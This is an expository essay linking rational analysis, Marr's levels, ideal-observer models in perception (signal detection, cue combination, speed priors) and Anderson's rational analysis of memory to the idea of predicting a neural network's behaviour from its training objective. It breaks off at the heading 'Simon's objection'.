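# Rational analysis and ideal-observer models as precedents for predicting neural networks from their training objective

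## Predicting a system's behavior from the problem it was shaped to solve

Rational analysis is a method in cognitive science for predicting what people do from the problems they face. A researcher states the goal of a mental process, such as memory, describes the environment in which people pursue that goal, makes minimal assumptions about their computational limits, and works out the best behavior under those conditions. The researcher then expects people to come close to it. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), the psychologist John R. Anderson asked whether human cognition can be predicted just by assuming that it responds optimally to the environment's demands. Perception research had earlier introduced the ideal observer, a theoretical device that performs a perceptual task, such as detecting a faint light, as well as the available information allows. Researchers now apply the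 same reasoning to artificial neural networks. They work out which behavior would score best on the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a network to minimize or maximize, and expect the trained network to behave roughly like that.

If natural selection, learning or engineering has adapted a system to a task, the system should behave roughly as the best solution would, because such processes tend to keep what works. Anyone who can work out the best solution can therefore predict the system's behavior without examining its internals. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, illustrates this inference with birds. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have strong spatial memory, even without knowing how their brains store locations. In experiments by Balda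 and Kamil, they did outperform scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, call this purposive explanation. They regard it as complementary to mechanistic explanation, which traces a phenomenon to its internal causes. For example, a physiologist can describe the heart's muscle and valves and also hold that its function is to pump blood.

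### Levels and stances

The standard account of how a system's purpose relates to its mechanism comes from the vision researcher David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

The computational level concerns what the cash register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where he started. Marr argued that these constraints define addition. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register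 adds. It might hold prices as decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might use binary. The level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. These can vary a great deal, and Marr mentioned a tic-tac-toe machine that two builders made out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

Marr thought that the levels were only loosely coupled and that the computational level was the most important. He compared researchers who look only at neurons to explain perception with someone who examines feathers to explain how birds fly and ignores aerodynamics. Rational analysis works at the computational level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks, treating the training objective as the computational problem and the weights and units as the implementation.

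The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a related scheme in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a person trying to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the player traces electrical states through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player relies on what the program and its parts are for and assumes that they work. From the intentional stance, the player attributes goals and information to the machine, also assumes that its design is optimal, and looks for the most rational move. A forecast of a trained network can likewise start from its weights, its function, or goals attributed to it. Objective-based prediction forecasts what a trained network will do from its training objective and data, without looking at its weights. It starts from function but borrows the assumption of optimal design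 from the intentional stance. It does not require deciding whether the network has beliefs or desires, or whether language models count as agents, a question that *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes as still in dispute.

### Bayes' rule

Many of the optimal solutions in this literature are inferences from uncertain evidence, and the rule for making them correctly is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and data d,

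P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before observing the data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after observing the data. P(d) only scales the result so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses sum to one.

Suppose a collection of text holds equal numbers of news reports and private letters, and at a certain point in a sentence the next word is A in 90% of the reports and 50% of the letters. A reader who cannot tell which kind of text this is should expect A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The reader then notices the word "today" earlier in the text, which occurs in 40% of the reports and 20% of the letters and has no other bearing on the next word. Since reports and letters were equally likely at first and "today"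 is twice as common in reports, the probability that the text is a report is now 2/3. The probability of A rises to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.77.

McCoy and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to next-word prediction and use it to predict that language models will be sensitive to the probability of the text they must produce. They argue that because the problem has this structure, a system that solves it well should behave as if it computed a prior and a likelihood, though they do not claim that any model actually does.

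### What a network minimizes

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the plain feed-forward kind, in which units called neurons pass numbers forward along connections. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Each neuron sums the numbers it receives, adds a number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. Designers choose the architecture, which is the number and arrangement of the neurons, and a learning algorithm sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. The algorithm runs training examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

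A network's training distribution is the set of inputs it trains on, with their frequencies. An input that never or almost never occurs there is off-distribution. A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy. If token x comes next in the data and the model gave it probability q(x), the loss on that token is −ln q(x). This is zero if the model was certain of x, and it grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let p(x) be the true probability of x in that context. The expected loss is then

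H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x).

Subtracting and adding Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model's parameters. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p agree on every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) proves. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which uses the same loss for sequences from particle physics, calls the entropy the irreducible loss.

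If B is the only alternative in the text where A comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives A probability 0.7 has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats, the lowest any forecast can achieve. A model that gives A probability 0.9 has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765 nats. This overconfident model has a lower loss when A comes next (0.105 nats against 0.357), but its loss when B comes next is so much higher (2.303 against 1.204) that it does worse on average. The difference in expected loss, 0.154 nats, is the divergence.

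"Optimal" in this example means optimal for one goal, one environment and one set of costs, and the answer moves when any of them does:

- **Goal.** If the score counted only correct guesses, the best policy would be to name A every time, which is right in 70% of cases. Naming A in 70% of cases and B in the rest is right only 58% of the time.
- **Environment.** If news reports made up 80% of the collection, the best forecast without a clue would be 0.82.
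- **Cost.** Keeping track of the word "today" lowers the expected loss by only about 0.005 nats per prediction. If the memory it takes costs more than that, the best system ignores the word.

A language model's total loss is its average loss over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If a context makes up one token in a million, and the model predicts 0.9 there when the true probability is 0.7, the error raises the total loss by only 0.00000015 nats. The model's predictions in a context that never occurs have no effect on the total.

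A trained network can depart from what this calculation suggests because of underfitting or inductive bias. Underfitting means that the network falls short of the lowest possible loss because it has too little capacity, data or training time. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. There are usually many such solutions. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that many different parameter settings compute the same function or reach the same loss. Differences between settings that compute the same function don't affect predictions of the network's behavior, but settings that only reach the same loss can behave differently on new inputs.

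Inductive bias matters even for ordinary text. A training set is a finite sample, and most long passages occur in it only once. A network would get the lowest loss on that sample by memorizing it, giving probability 1 to whichever token followed each such passage. Predicting that the network will instead give the true probabilities assumes something about how networks generalize.

### Four assumptions

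Every prediction of a mind's or a network's behavior from its objective rests on four assumptions: that the objective is the right one, that the environment is described correctly, that the system comes near the optimum, and that the optimum determines the behavior in the case in question.

The objective is much easier to establish for a neural network than for human memory. A theorist of memory has to propose a goal, and can propose another if the prediction fails. Dennett observed that people do the same in everyday life when a prediction about someone fails, revising the goals or information they ascribed to that person before they doubt the person's rationality. Someone predicting a network mostly can't do this, because engineers wrote the objective down. Ku and colleagues describe the objective as the one aspect of modern AI systems that researchers understand well. But many systems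 have more than one objective. After training a language model to predict the next word, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. McCoy and colleagues left this second phase out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer first phase does more to shape the model. That was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but which objective has more influence can't be read from the code.

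The advantage in describing the environment depends on who has access to the training data. The entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges that most statistical models in the field lack hard evidence that they describe the environments people live in. This leaves theorists open to the charge that they invent environments to fit the data. A neural network's developer can count what is in the training set. Outsiders often have to use public text as a substitute because, as Ku and colleagues note, companies keep the training data of many leading systems private.

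A network, unlike a mind, has a measurable loss, but for natural text nobody knows how far that loss is from the optimum. The distance is the loss minus the entropy of the data, and the entropy is unknown because, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, researchers have only samples from the true distribution. They can calculate the distance exactly when they generate the training data from a rule they chose.

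Chater and Oaksford warn that even nearly optimal solutions need not resemble the best one. For example, in the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of places, routes of almost minimal length can differ greatly from the shortest route and from each other. With cross-entropy, a small excess loss does limit how far a model's predictions can be from the optimal ones, at least in common contexts. By Pinsker's inequality, if the excess loss in a context is 0.01 nats, the model's probability for any token there is off by at most about 0.07. A low average loss doesn't rule out large errors in rare contexts, because those errors barely affect the average.

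Networks offer the least advantage for the assumption that the optimum determines a single behavior in the case being predicted. Dennett allowed that the goals and information one ascribes to a chess computer may not dictate any single best move. Marr's cash register has the same problem, although he held that its constraints define addition uniquely. A register that counts up to 999.99 and then starts again from zero also satisfies all four constraints. In a small grocery where every bill is below that limit, a year of receipts would not distinguish it from a register that does ordinary addition. Similarly, a network's training loss is the same however it would behave on off-distribution inputs, so the forecast has to come from its inductive bias. Experimenters can retrain a network from different random starting values and compare the copies on the input in question, which they cannot do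 with a species. If the copies behave differently, the objective and data did not determine the result, though matching behavior may still come from a bias they share.

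## Ideal observers in perception research, 1950s to 2010s

Perception researchers can meet the assumptions behind such predictions more fully than most people who study the mind, because they decide what counts as a correct answer, choose how often each stimulus appears, and can often measure how noisy a person's senses are. They can then calculate how an ideal observer would perform and compare it with what people do.

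The mathematics of ideal observers came from radar. In 1954 Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox, at the University of Michigan, published a theory of how best to detect a signal in noise. The psychologist Wilson Tanner and others there applied it to human sight and hearing. In 1966 David Green and John Swets wrote the textbook that made signal detection theory standard in psychology.

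### The best possible detector

Suppose a faint light appears on only some trials of an experiment, and after each trial a person says whether it was there. Random noise in the eye and brain, plus the light if there is one, produces an internal response x. Strong responses are more common when the light is on, but noise alone sometimes produces them. Signal detection theory specifies which values of x should lead to a "yes".

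If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the observer should give whichever answer is more probably right. By Bayes' rule, that means saying yes when

p(x | signal) × P(signal) > p(x | noise) × P(noise),

or, after rearranging,

p(x | signal) / p(x | noise) > P(noise) / P(signal).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which contains all the information in x that is relevant to the decision. The priors set the threshold on the right. If a miss causes a greater loss than a false alarm, the threshold falls in proportion. No other rule that uses the same x has a lower expected loss.

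In the simplest case, noise alone produces responses that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal raises the mean to d′ (pronounced "d-prime") without changing the spread. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then d′x − d′²/2. This rises steadily with x, so the ideal rule is to say yes whenever x exceeds a criterion

c = d′/2 + ln[P(noise) / P(signal)] / d′.

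The quantity d′ is the observer's sensitivity. Researchers estimate it from the proportion of signal trials on which the person says yes (hits) and the proportion of noise trials on which the person says yes (false alarms):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal distribution. A person with 72.6% hits and 27.4% false alarms has a d′ of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. So does a person with 84.1% hits and 42.1% false alarms, who is simply readier to say yes. A raw count of detected lights would have mistaken that readiness for better eyesight.

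The formula for c also predicts how people should change their answers when signals become rarer. If the light appears on only one trial in four, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2 moves its criterion from 0.6 to 1.52. It then reports only 38% of the lights, but it is right on 80% of trials, compared with 73% at the old criterion. Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed many experiments of this kind in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* and found that in most of them people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

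One explanation they discuss is that the last part of the move barely improves accuracy. In the example, a person who moves the criterion two-thirds of the way loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, but reports 50% of the lights, while the ideal observer reports 38%. Chater and Oaksford's warning that nearly optimal solutions need not resemble the best one therefore applies even when the solution is a single number. When accuracy changes this little near the optimum, the optimum predicts a person's score much better than their answers.

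### Efficiency and where information is lost

In 1958 Tanner and Birdsall published definitions of d′ and of efficiency, a measure of how close an observer comes to the ideal. Efficiency is the square of the ratio of the human d′ to the ideal d′. If a person's d′ on a task is 1.2 and the ideal observer's is 2.4, the person's efficiency is (1.2/2.4)² = 0.25.

Squaring d′ makes efficiency easier to interpret. When an ideal observer knows exactly what signal to look for in random noise, its squared d′ is proportional to the signal's energy. An efficiency of 25% therefore means that the ideal observer would need a quarter of the energy to do as well as the person.

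A figure of 25% doesn't show where the other 75% was lost. Before the brain uses the information, the lens blurs the image, and the retina's receptors sample it at a limited number of points and absorb light in random amounts. Wilson Geisler's sequential ideal-observer analysis, published in 1989, adds these limits one at a time. The researcher calculates the best possible performance from the stimulus, then from the image behind the lens, then from the receptors' signals, and compares this last result with human performance. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes the benefit as separating the effects of the eye's initial encoding from inefficiency in the decisions that follow.

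Suppose that the ideal d′ is 2.4 for the stimulus, 2.0 for the image behind the lens and 1.5 for the receptors' signals, and that the person again reaches 1.2. The squared ratio of each d′ to the one before it is 69% for the lens, 56% for the receptors and 64% for everything after them, which multiply to the same 25%. In this example the brain loses about a third of what it receives, much less than the overall figure suggests.

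Physiologists use the same calculation on single neurons. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes how Barlow and colleagues used an ideal detector to compute the probability of detecting light based on the number of photons the receptors absorbed. They then related the results to the responses of ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain.

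Efficiency can also be very low, and how it changes between stimuli can reveal why. *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (Pelli, Farell and Moore, 2003) starts from the detection of gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes. An ideal observer adds up the evidence from all the stripes, so it needs the same total energy however many there are. People's efficiency falls in inverse proportion to the number of stripes, so someone with an efficiency of 20% for one stripe would have about 5% for four. This is roughly what would happen if a person had separate detectors for the parts and saw the grating only when at least one of them responded. Each part would then need nearly as much energy as it would alone, so the total would grow with the number of parts.

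Pelli and colleagues tested whether people do better with objects more familiar than gratings. They used words, which adults have read for most of their lives, and found the same handicap, with efficiency falling in inverse proportion to the number of letters. Someone who assumed that a lifetime of practice brings perception close to the optimum would not have predicted this. The researchers needed the ideal observer to separate the difficulty of the task from the limits of the reader.

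### Combining sight and touch

The best-known success of the optimality assumption in perception research concerns cases where two senses provide information about the same thing, such as the height of an object that a person both sees and holds. According to Ernst (2006), having both sources is useful because one sense can substitute if the other fails, and because the combined estimate can be more reliable than either alone.

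Let x₁ and x₂ be two estimates that are right on average and have independent noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weighted average wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ has variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

To find the weight that makes this smallest, set its derivative to zero: 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0. Then

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each estimate gets a weight proportional to its reliability, the reciprocal of its variance. The combined estimate has variance σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), which is lower than that of either estimate alone. If the noise is normal and the prior is flat, Bayes' rule gives the same combined estimate.

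With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined standard deviation is √0.8, or 0.89. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.92, which is hard to tell from 0.89 in an experiment. Good precision alone is therefore weak evidence that people use the right weights. A stronger test is to make the two senses disagree slightly and measure which one the person follows.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran that test in 2002 with four people who did not know its purpose. The participants judged the height of a raised ridge, which averaged 55 mm. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots reflected in a mirror and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back as a solid object would. The experimenters made vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of noise.

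They first measured each sense alone. People compared two ridges, presented for a second each, and said which was taller. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch, and by sight about 4% without visual noise and 20% with the most noise. Since the square of this threshold is proportional to the variance of the estimate, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise.

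The experimenters then had people see and feel each ridge at the same time, with the two heights differing by up to 6 mm. Suppose a ridge looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall. If vision has a weight of 0.8, the ridge should seem as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm. People's matches and the precision of their combined judgments were both close to the predictions. Visual noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was presented. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed the conflict between the two heights.

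This was a true forecast because Ernst and Banks calculated both the weights and the combined precision from separate measurements, leaving nothing to adjust. The model also explained an older finding called visual capture, in which people who grasp a square while seeing it through a lens that makes it look rectangular generally perceive a rectangle. According to the model, vision dominates in such cases because it is usually less noisy. Touch should dominate when vision is noisy enough, and judgments did follow touch in the noisiest condition.

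Many later experiments found the same pattern. *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch* (Helbig and Ernst, 2007) extended the work from size to shape. But Rahnev and Denison point out that the successful experiments used trained observers, many trials, and two cues that nearly agreed. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) also note that earlier near-optimal results for vision and touch came from experiments where the seen and felt stimuli were in the same place.

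Some exceptions occur even under those conditions. Rahnev and Denison cite an experiment on locating objects by sight and sound in which people treated vision as more reliable than it was, and one on surface texture in which they gave vision too little weight. In several other experiments, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children do not combine the senses optimally until they are about ten. Published results may also make the theory look more accurate than it is, because researchers who expect an optimal result may not report a suboptimal one or may give it less prominence.

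People also tend to ignore one cue when the two differ widely. This departs from the formula, but it is sensible if the cues probably come from different objects. An ideal observer that considers this possibility would do something similar. The error is then in the task description, which assumed a single object.

### A prior for slow motion

The model in the ridge experiment treated all heights as equally likely, so the prior did not affect its estimates. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed an explanation of some motion illusions that depended mainly on the prior. A low-contrast pattern usually seems to move more slowly than the same pattern at high contrast. They argued that an ideal observer would perceive this in a world where most things are still or slow, because it should rely more on that expectation when the evidence is poor.

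The size of the illusion follows from Bayes' rule. Let m be the measured speed and σ the standard deviation of its noise, and let a be the slope of the logarithm of the prior near m. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior for speed v is

−(v − m)² / 2σ² + av.

This is highest at v = m + aσ². Since slower speeds are more likely, a is negative, and the best estimate is lower than the measurement. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, and doubling σ makes the error four times as large.

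Weiss and colleagues had assumed a normal distribution for the prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, estimated its shape from people's judgments. The illusion depends on the product aσ², so a steep prior with little noise predicts the same error as a shallow prior with a lot of noise. They separated the two by measuring how inconsistent people's answers were. Noise makes a person answer differently when the same pair of stimuli is shown again, whereas the slope of the prior shifts all the answers in one direction.

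Five people watched pairs of moving gratings and chose the one that looked faster, 80 times in each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast. For all five, the prior inferred from their choices was highest at the slowest speed and fell as speed increased, as the 2002 proposal required. But it fell much more gradually at high speeds than a normal distribution does. The new model, with 18 adjustable parameters, fitted the choices almost as well as a separate curve for every condition, which took 144 parameters.

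The 2002 model, with only two adjustable parameters, did significantly worse. For some people its predictions were little better than chance, though this was partly because the procedure concentrated trials where the two gratings seemed equally fast. The model got the direction of the illusion right but not its size. It implied that the illusion would be equally strong at all speeds, but the illusion weakened at high speeds.

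Stocker and Simoncelli inferred the prior from the same kind of judgments it was meant to explain, rather than measuring how often different speeds occur in the world. Measuring this for the image on the retina would require accounting for every movement of the eyes, head and body, which they considered difficult. They acknowledged that inferring the prior leaves the model flexible. Other researchers had reported that fast gratings look faster, not slower, at low contrast. None of Stocker and Simoncelli's five subjects showed this effect, but they noted that their model could have fitted it with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

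Rahnev and Denison cite several studies that did find the reverse illusion at high speeds, and treat these as a challenge to the slow-speed prior as a general explanation. The role of noise is also an open question. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, Yu, Kemp and Domini were still testing whether contrast changes the noise in people's speed estimates at all.

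### The review of suboptimal decisions

By the 2010s many researchers described human perception as close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison collected contrary results to correct this view, and they found some in every class of perceptual task with a calculable optimum. The table gives a selection.

| Task | What an ideal observer does | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Say which way a grating tilts, when both answers are equally likely | Favors neither answer | Showed a significant bias in 57 of 68 sessions, with 17 people |
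| Judge from two stimuli instead of one | Raises d′ by a factor of √2 | Often gained less, and in a few studies more |
| Score as many points as possible in a limited time | Gives up some accuracy for speed | Usually took too long over each decision |
| Search scans or luggage for rare targets | Takes the time needed to keep misses very low | Missed too many, even when they were trained professionals |
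| Rate confidence in a decision | Uses all the information behind the decision | Lost 23% of it in one study, with other studies ranging from almost no loss to larger ones |

In the tilt experiment, some people favor one answer and some the other, so the group's average can look unbiased even when hardly anyone is.

People may fall further short of the ideal observer in more realistic tasks. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among more than two options. Most of the information in the sensory representation was missing from the representation they used to decide.

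In the review, "suboptimal" means departing from a standard set of assumptions: normally distributed noise, the experimenter's own priors and costs, and the best decision rule. Some departures may work well outside the laboratory. For example, people tend to repeat their previous answer, which is a mistake when the experimenter has shuffled the trials but reasonable in a world where things mostly stay the same. Aftereffects, such as a vertical line looking tilted after someone has stared at a slanted one, may come from efficient coding, in which neurons match their limited range to recent input.

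Rahnev and Denison argued that "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the noise, the prior, the costs and the decision rule, and that researchers can adjust these to preserve a claim of optimality. A theorem in decision theory shows that, for any decision rule, given the noise and the costs, some prior makes the rule optimal. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers build "observer models", test each of the four components in new experiments, and stop asking whether the whole is optimal.

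The journal printed the article with commentaries, whose writers disagreed about how much of it to accept. Claire Chambers and Konrad Kording doubted that the field was as preoccupied with optimality as the article claimed. Of the articles they analyzed on optimality in human behavior from 1995 to 2018, 30% claimed optimal or nearly optimal behavior and 25% claimed the opposite. They defended Bayesian models as a benchmark with explicit assumptions. Their count is a useful corrective, but *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) still describes near-optimality as the general consensus in research on the senses and movement.

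Hilary Barth, Sara Cordes and Andrea Patalano thought the criticism should extend to the broad claim that perception is Bayesian inference. They considered it as untestable as the claim that perception is optimal, because a determined modeler can nearly always find a Bayesian model that fits. Romain Brette objected to how both sides frame the problem. In a laboratory, the observer only estimates the values of variables the experimenter has already chosen. An ideal observer for a task like judging tilted gratings therefore offers little guidance on the hard part of seeing outside the laboratory, which is working out what objects there are and how they relate.

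Another commentary defended optimality as a well-supported assumption that follows from evolution, since organisms compete to survive and reproduce. That argument supports expecting organisms to perform well over a lifetime on tasks that mattered to survival, once all trade-offs are considered. It gives much weaker support to a numerical prediction of how well a person will judge gratings in an hour-long experiment.

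### Forecast and yardstick

Some researchers in this literature use an optimum to predict what people will do. Others have had more success using it as a benchmark, measuring how far people fall short and trying to explain the gap.

Optimal models have usually predicted the direction of an effect but often missed its size. People shift their criterion when signals become rare, and low contrast makes slow patterns look slower, but in both cases the first optimal model got the amount wrong. Cue combination is the main area where quantitative predictions have held up repeatedly, and even there they have many exceptions. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* (2016) is more favorable, calling Bayesian models the best predictors of performance in perception and movement, provided they incorporate the right cues and priors. Researchers often choose those after seeing the data, in which case a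 good fit is no evidence that they could have predicted the behavior in advance.

An ideal observer is a useful benchmark whether or not people come close to matching it. Pelli and colleagues learned something about how people read from the fact that efficiency was low and fell in a regular way. The benchmark can also be used to compare groups. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) compared autistic and non-autistic people with an optimal Bayesian observer. Both groups deviated more from the optimum when contrast was low, and the size of the deviation did not differ significantly between them. Researchers have also compared convolutional neural networks, which process images, with this kind of benchmark.

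The weakness of the ideal observer as a benchmark is that a gap between human and ideal performance can have many causes. Rahnev and Denison list 13 candidates, including limited capacity, a habitual prior that does not suit the experiment, a preference for accuracy over reward, and supposedly irrelevant details of the experiment that lead people to change their strategy. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) notes that earlier reports of suboptimal perception could not distinguish a wrong strategy from a right one carried out imprecisely. The distinction matters for prediction because a person with the wrong strategy will make systematic errors on new stimuli, while a person who calculates imprecisely will mostly be inconsistent.

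The ridge experiment stood out because Ernst and Banks measured people's limits in one task and used those limits to predict behavior in another. Stocker and Simoncelli proposed the same test for the slow-speed prior. If people are Bayesian observers, the prior and noise inferred from one experiment should predict how the same people judge motion in a different one. They warned that the test might not be straightforward, because people may hold different expectations for different parts of the visual field.

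## Rational analysis of memory, reasoning and everyday prediction, 1990 to 2006

An experimenter sets the task in a perceptual study, but a researcher studying memory or everyday reasoning must first decide what these abilities are for and what kind of world people use them in. Anderson proposed a procedure for this, called rational analysis, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) and a 1991 article. He had earlier worked on a theory of the mind's architecture, meaning its permanent parts and how they work together, but in rational analysis he wanted to derive predictions from the statistics of the environment instead of assumptions about how the mind is built.

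The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the method as six steps:

1. State exactly what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behavior given the goal, the environment and the limits.
5. Compare this behavior with the published evidence.
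6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the analysis and repeat.

Rational analysis has to assume as little as possible about the mind's limits. If a theorist could add a small memory store or a slow search whenever it helped fit the data, the predictions would come from those limits, and the result would be an ordinary theory of mechanism. Anderson's analysis of memory assumes only one limit, that considering a memory takes effort. Matt Jones and Bradley Love later objected that analyses of this kind leave out too much of how the mind works.

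The procedure leaves theorists more freedom in describing the environment, and its last two steps let them revise that description until it fits results already published. A fit is stronger evidence if the researcher measured the environment separately. The best-known analyses of memory, reasoning and everyday prediction differ a great deal in how much they rely on such separate measurements.

### Memory and the odds of needing it

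Anderson argued that some of the memory failures people complain about are unavoidable, because a system holding a vast number of items can't keep all of them instantly available. The best it can do is make the items a person is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve.

Let p be the need probability, the probability that a person needs a particular memory now. Let G be the gain from retrieving the right memory and C the effort of considering one. An ideal system considers memories from highest to lowest need probability and stops when pG falls below C. If a successful retrieval is worth 100 times the effort of considering a memory, the search should stop when the need probability falls below 1%.

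The theory is easier to state in terms of need odds, q = p/(1 − p), which range from zero to infinity. Most memories have odds near zero and a few have much higher odds. Suppose the number of memories with odds x is proportional to x^−k, as it is for many skewed quantities, such as the frequencies of words and the sizes of firms. The time taken to reach a memory with odds q depends on how many memories come before it:

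∫ a x^−k dx, from q to infinity, = [a / (k − 1)] × q^−(k − 1).

When k = 2, a common value, halving the need odds doubles the retrieval time. If need odds fall as a power of the time since a memory was last used, retrieval time should rise as a power of that time. Similarly, if people recall an item when their noisy estimate of its need odds exceeds a threshold, the odds of recall should be roughly a power of the need odds. The theory thus predicts the shape of a forgetting curve but not its steepness.

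Psychologists had known the shape of these curves for a long time. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. With the delay T in hours, his savings fit the formula 47.56 × T^−0.126 percent, which gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. The fraction he lost per day shrank over time, whereas many psychologists had expected forgetting to be exponential, with people losing the same fraction of what remains in each unit of time. Someone who kept losing a third of what remained every day would have almost nothing left after a month.

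The number of trials needed to relearn a list also falls as a power function of the days spent practicing it. The effect of spacing is harder to explain. People do better on a test soon after the second of two study sessions if the sessions were close together, but they do better on a much later test if the sessions were further apart. If forgetting were the only factor, people would always do better with sessions close together, because the first session would be more recent.

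In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler tested whether the environment has the same structure. They examined the words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days, the words adults said to children, and the senders of the email Anderson received from March 1985 to December 1989. They reasoned that a headline word requires readers to recall what it refers to, and that a message requires its recipient to recall something about the sender.

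For each item, they counted appearances in a window of 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) and checked whether the item appeared on the next day (or in the next utterance). For example, "Reagan" appeared 52 times in one window of headlines. They estimated the need probability after 52 uses as the proportion of all words with 52 appearances that also appeared on day 101.

In all three records, the probability that an item would appear next was proportional to how often it had appeared before. In headlines this probability equaled the item's past proportion, while in mail it was 0.9 times as large and in speech to children 0.76 times. The shortfall in mail and speech reflects the rate at which new items appear. On logarithmic scales, need odds rose with frequency in a straight line, as the theory required, except for items that appeared more than 50 times. Anderson and Schooler set these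 aside because they were very few, mainly words like "of" and two of Anderson's correspondents.

The odds of an item appearing again also fell as a power of the time since it last appeared, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for mail. For headlines, a word last seen ten days ago has about a fifth of the odds of a word seen yesterday. An exponential curve did not fit any of the three records.

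The spacing effect also appeared. Among words that occurred exactly twice in a window, those with occurrences close together were more likely to return than those with occurrences far apart if the second occurrence was recent, but less likely if it was long ago. This makes sense as a Bayesian inference, because a name that was in the headlines for one week last spring probably belonged to a story that is now over, while a name that appeared twice, a month apart, is more likely to be of lasting interest.

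Anderson and Schooler measured the environment, and their counts could have contradicted the theory, so the match is impressive even though the theory explained old findings about memory and did not forecast new ones. However, matching only the shape of a curve is an easier test than matching its steepness. Headlines and mail also stood in for everything people need to remember, because following people around to record every demand on their memory was not feasible. Human memory evolved long before newspapers, but finding similar curves in three such different records makes it more plausible that these curves are common in human environments. Anderson and Schooler believed that memory has its structure because the environment does, though they conceded that the resemblance could be accidental.

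They also proposed a formula for the strength of a memory. Each encounter with an item adds strength that decays as a power of time, and decays faster if the previous encounter was recent. The formula reproduced the results of a spacing experiment when the initial decay exponent was set to 0.125, and those of an experiment on forgetting over a few seconds when it was set to 1.5. They chose the exponent separately for each experiment, so these results show that the formula can describe the data but not that it could have predicted them.

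### Simon's objection

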